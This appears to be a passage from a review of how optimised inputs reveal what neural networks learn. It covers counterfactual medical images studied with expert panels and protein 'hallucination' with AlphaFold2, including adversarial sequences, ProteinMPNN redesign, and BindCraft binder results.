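In medicine, researchers often don't know in advance what a classifier uses and want to find out. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) combines a generator called StylEx with a panel of technical, medical and social experts. StylEx finds separate visual attributes that influence a classifier and shows how changing each one alters an image. The panel then discusses what each attribute might be and why it could be associated with the prediction.

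The study applied this to photographs of the outside of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. The classifiers predicted characteristics such as sex and race, and conditions such as raised blood pressure. According to the study, the discussions revealed associations that technical or clinical experts would probably have missed alone. A mixed panel is useful because an attribute might reflect biology, the way a hospital takes its images, or which patients it treats.

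A panel can still agree on a convincing but wrong explanation, so its interpretation is best treated as a hypothesis to test on real images. DeGrave and colleagues ran such a test by swapping markers between chest X-rays.

The generator can also add changes that distract the panel. *TACE* (2024) criticises StylEx for often changing the shape of the organ, which may not correspond to any real medical condition. If the shape changes along with the feature that affects the prediction, experts may explain the shape instead of that feature.

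*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* used a classifier to guide a diffusion model that generates counterfactual images of the retina. In its user study, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones. This is good evidence that the images are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the classifier.

The study also suggests showing patients with diabetes how their retina might look after good or poor control of their blood sugar. This use would need further evidence, because the counterfactual images are made to change the classifier's prediction, not to forecast what will happen to a patient's eye.

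### Proteins made in the laboratory

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually folded into a particular shape. Networks such as AlphaFold2 predict the shape from the sequence and estimate how reliable each prediction is. Researchers can optimise a sequence using these networks much as they would optimise an input to a classifier, although the networks are not classifiers themselves. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* calls this "activation maximization", but protein designers usually call it hallucination.

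Proteins have the advantage that a laboratory can make the optimised input and see whether the prediction is physically possible. The sequence can nearly always exist as a molecule, but that molecule may not be able to fold into the predicted shape.

Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, optimised random sequences against such a network and produced 129 of the resulting proteins in bacteria. Of these, 27 (21%) formed particles of uniform size and had spectra consistent with the predicted structures. The spectra show roughly how much of a protein consists of helices and sheets, but not its exact shape. The researchers determined the full structures of three proteins, and all three closely matched the predictions. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, a later review, gives a figure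 of 62 soluble proteins. The figure of 27 is probably lower because it reflects a stricter test.

These results show that an optimised input can be both new and physically possible, even without a rule that describes folding. The network had learned enough about real proteins for some of its predictions to hold outside the training data, but most of the sequences did not pass the test.

Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) had much worse results at first in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*. They wanted proteins in which several identical chains fit together in a ring. Their search started from a random sequence, gave AlphaFold2 the required number of copies of it, and changed the sequence to increase both AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted structure. The search usually found a confident prediction within a few hundred steps.

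Wicky and colleagues tested 150 of these designs in bacteria. Almost none produced a useful amount of soluble protein, and none of the few slightly soluble ones passed both the size and spectrum tests. They suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which AlphaFold2 confidently but wrongly predicted would fold, and compared them to the unrealistic images that activation maximisation produces for image classifiers.

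They therefore kept the predicted shapes and discarded the sequences. A second network, ProteinMPNN, proposed 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and AlphaFold2 checked whether each sequence would still fold into that shape. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 dissolved in large amounts, and the median yield rose from 9 to 247 mg per litre of culture. At least 21 had the correct number of chains. The team solved crystal structures for seven, in which the atoms were typically 0.6 ångströms from their predicted positions, less than the length of a chemical bond.

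The redesigned proteins had to meet slightly different selection criteria, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. But the difference is far too large for that to be a likely explanation. The shapes that the original search found were often possible, and the main fault was in the sequences it chose for them.

In the second round, AlphaFold2's confidence was useful for choosing among a few dozen sequences from another network, though it had been misleading after hundreds of search steps aimed at increasing it. A score becomes a less reliable check on the result the more heavily a search optimises it.

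Wicky and colleagues ran the sequences through RoseTTAFold2, an independent structure predictor. It confidently predicted structures for almost all the redesigned sequences, but failed to do so for most of the original ones. This check could have flagged the original sequences before the laboratory work, which supports using a second model to check optimised inputs.

BindCraft, a more recent method, includes several of these safeguards. It designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, it starts with a random sequence, uses AlphaFold2 to predict how the protein and target would fit together, and sends gradients back through the network's confidence scores to improve the sequence. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* explains that another network then redesigns the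 parts of the protein that do not touch the target. The search uses five versions of AlphaFold2 to reduce the influence of any one. BindCraft then filters the designs with a version trained on single proteins and with physics-based software.

Pacesa, Nickel, Schellhaas and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, report that 10% to 100% of tested designs worked, depending on the target. Princeton's lecture slides, *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2026), give an overall rate of 46%. These rates measure binding to the target among designs that passed the filters, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures for solubility and folding, and they do not show how much each safeguard contributed.

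*Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* tested the method as a user would, without retraining or adjusting it. BindCraft was developed for small proteins, but the study used it to design peptides, which are shorter chains, so earlier results were a weaker guide to how it would perform. It produced peptides that bound to the cancer-related protein MDM2 and to one site on another protein, WDR5. For PD-1 and PD-L1, a pair of proteins that help regulate the immune system, laboratory tests detected no binding.
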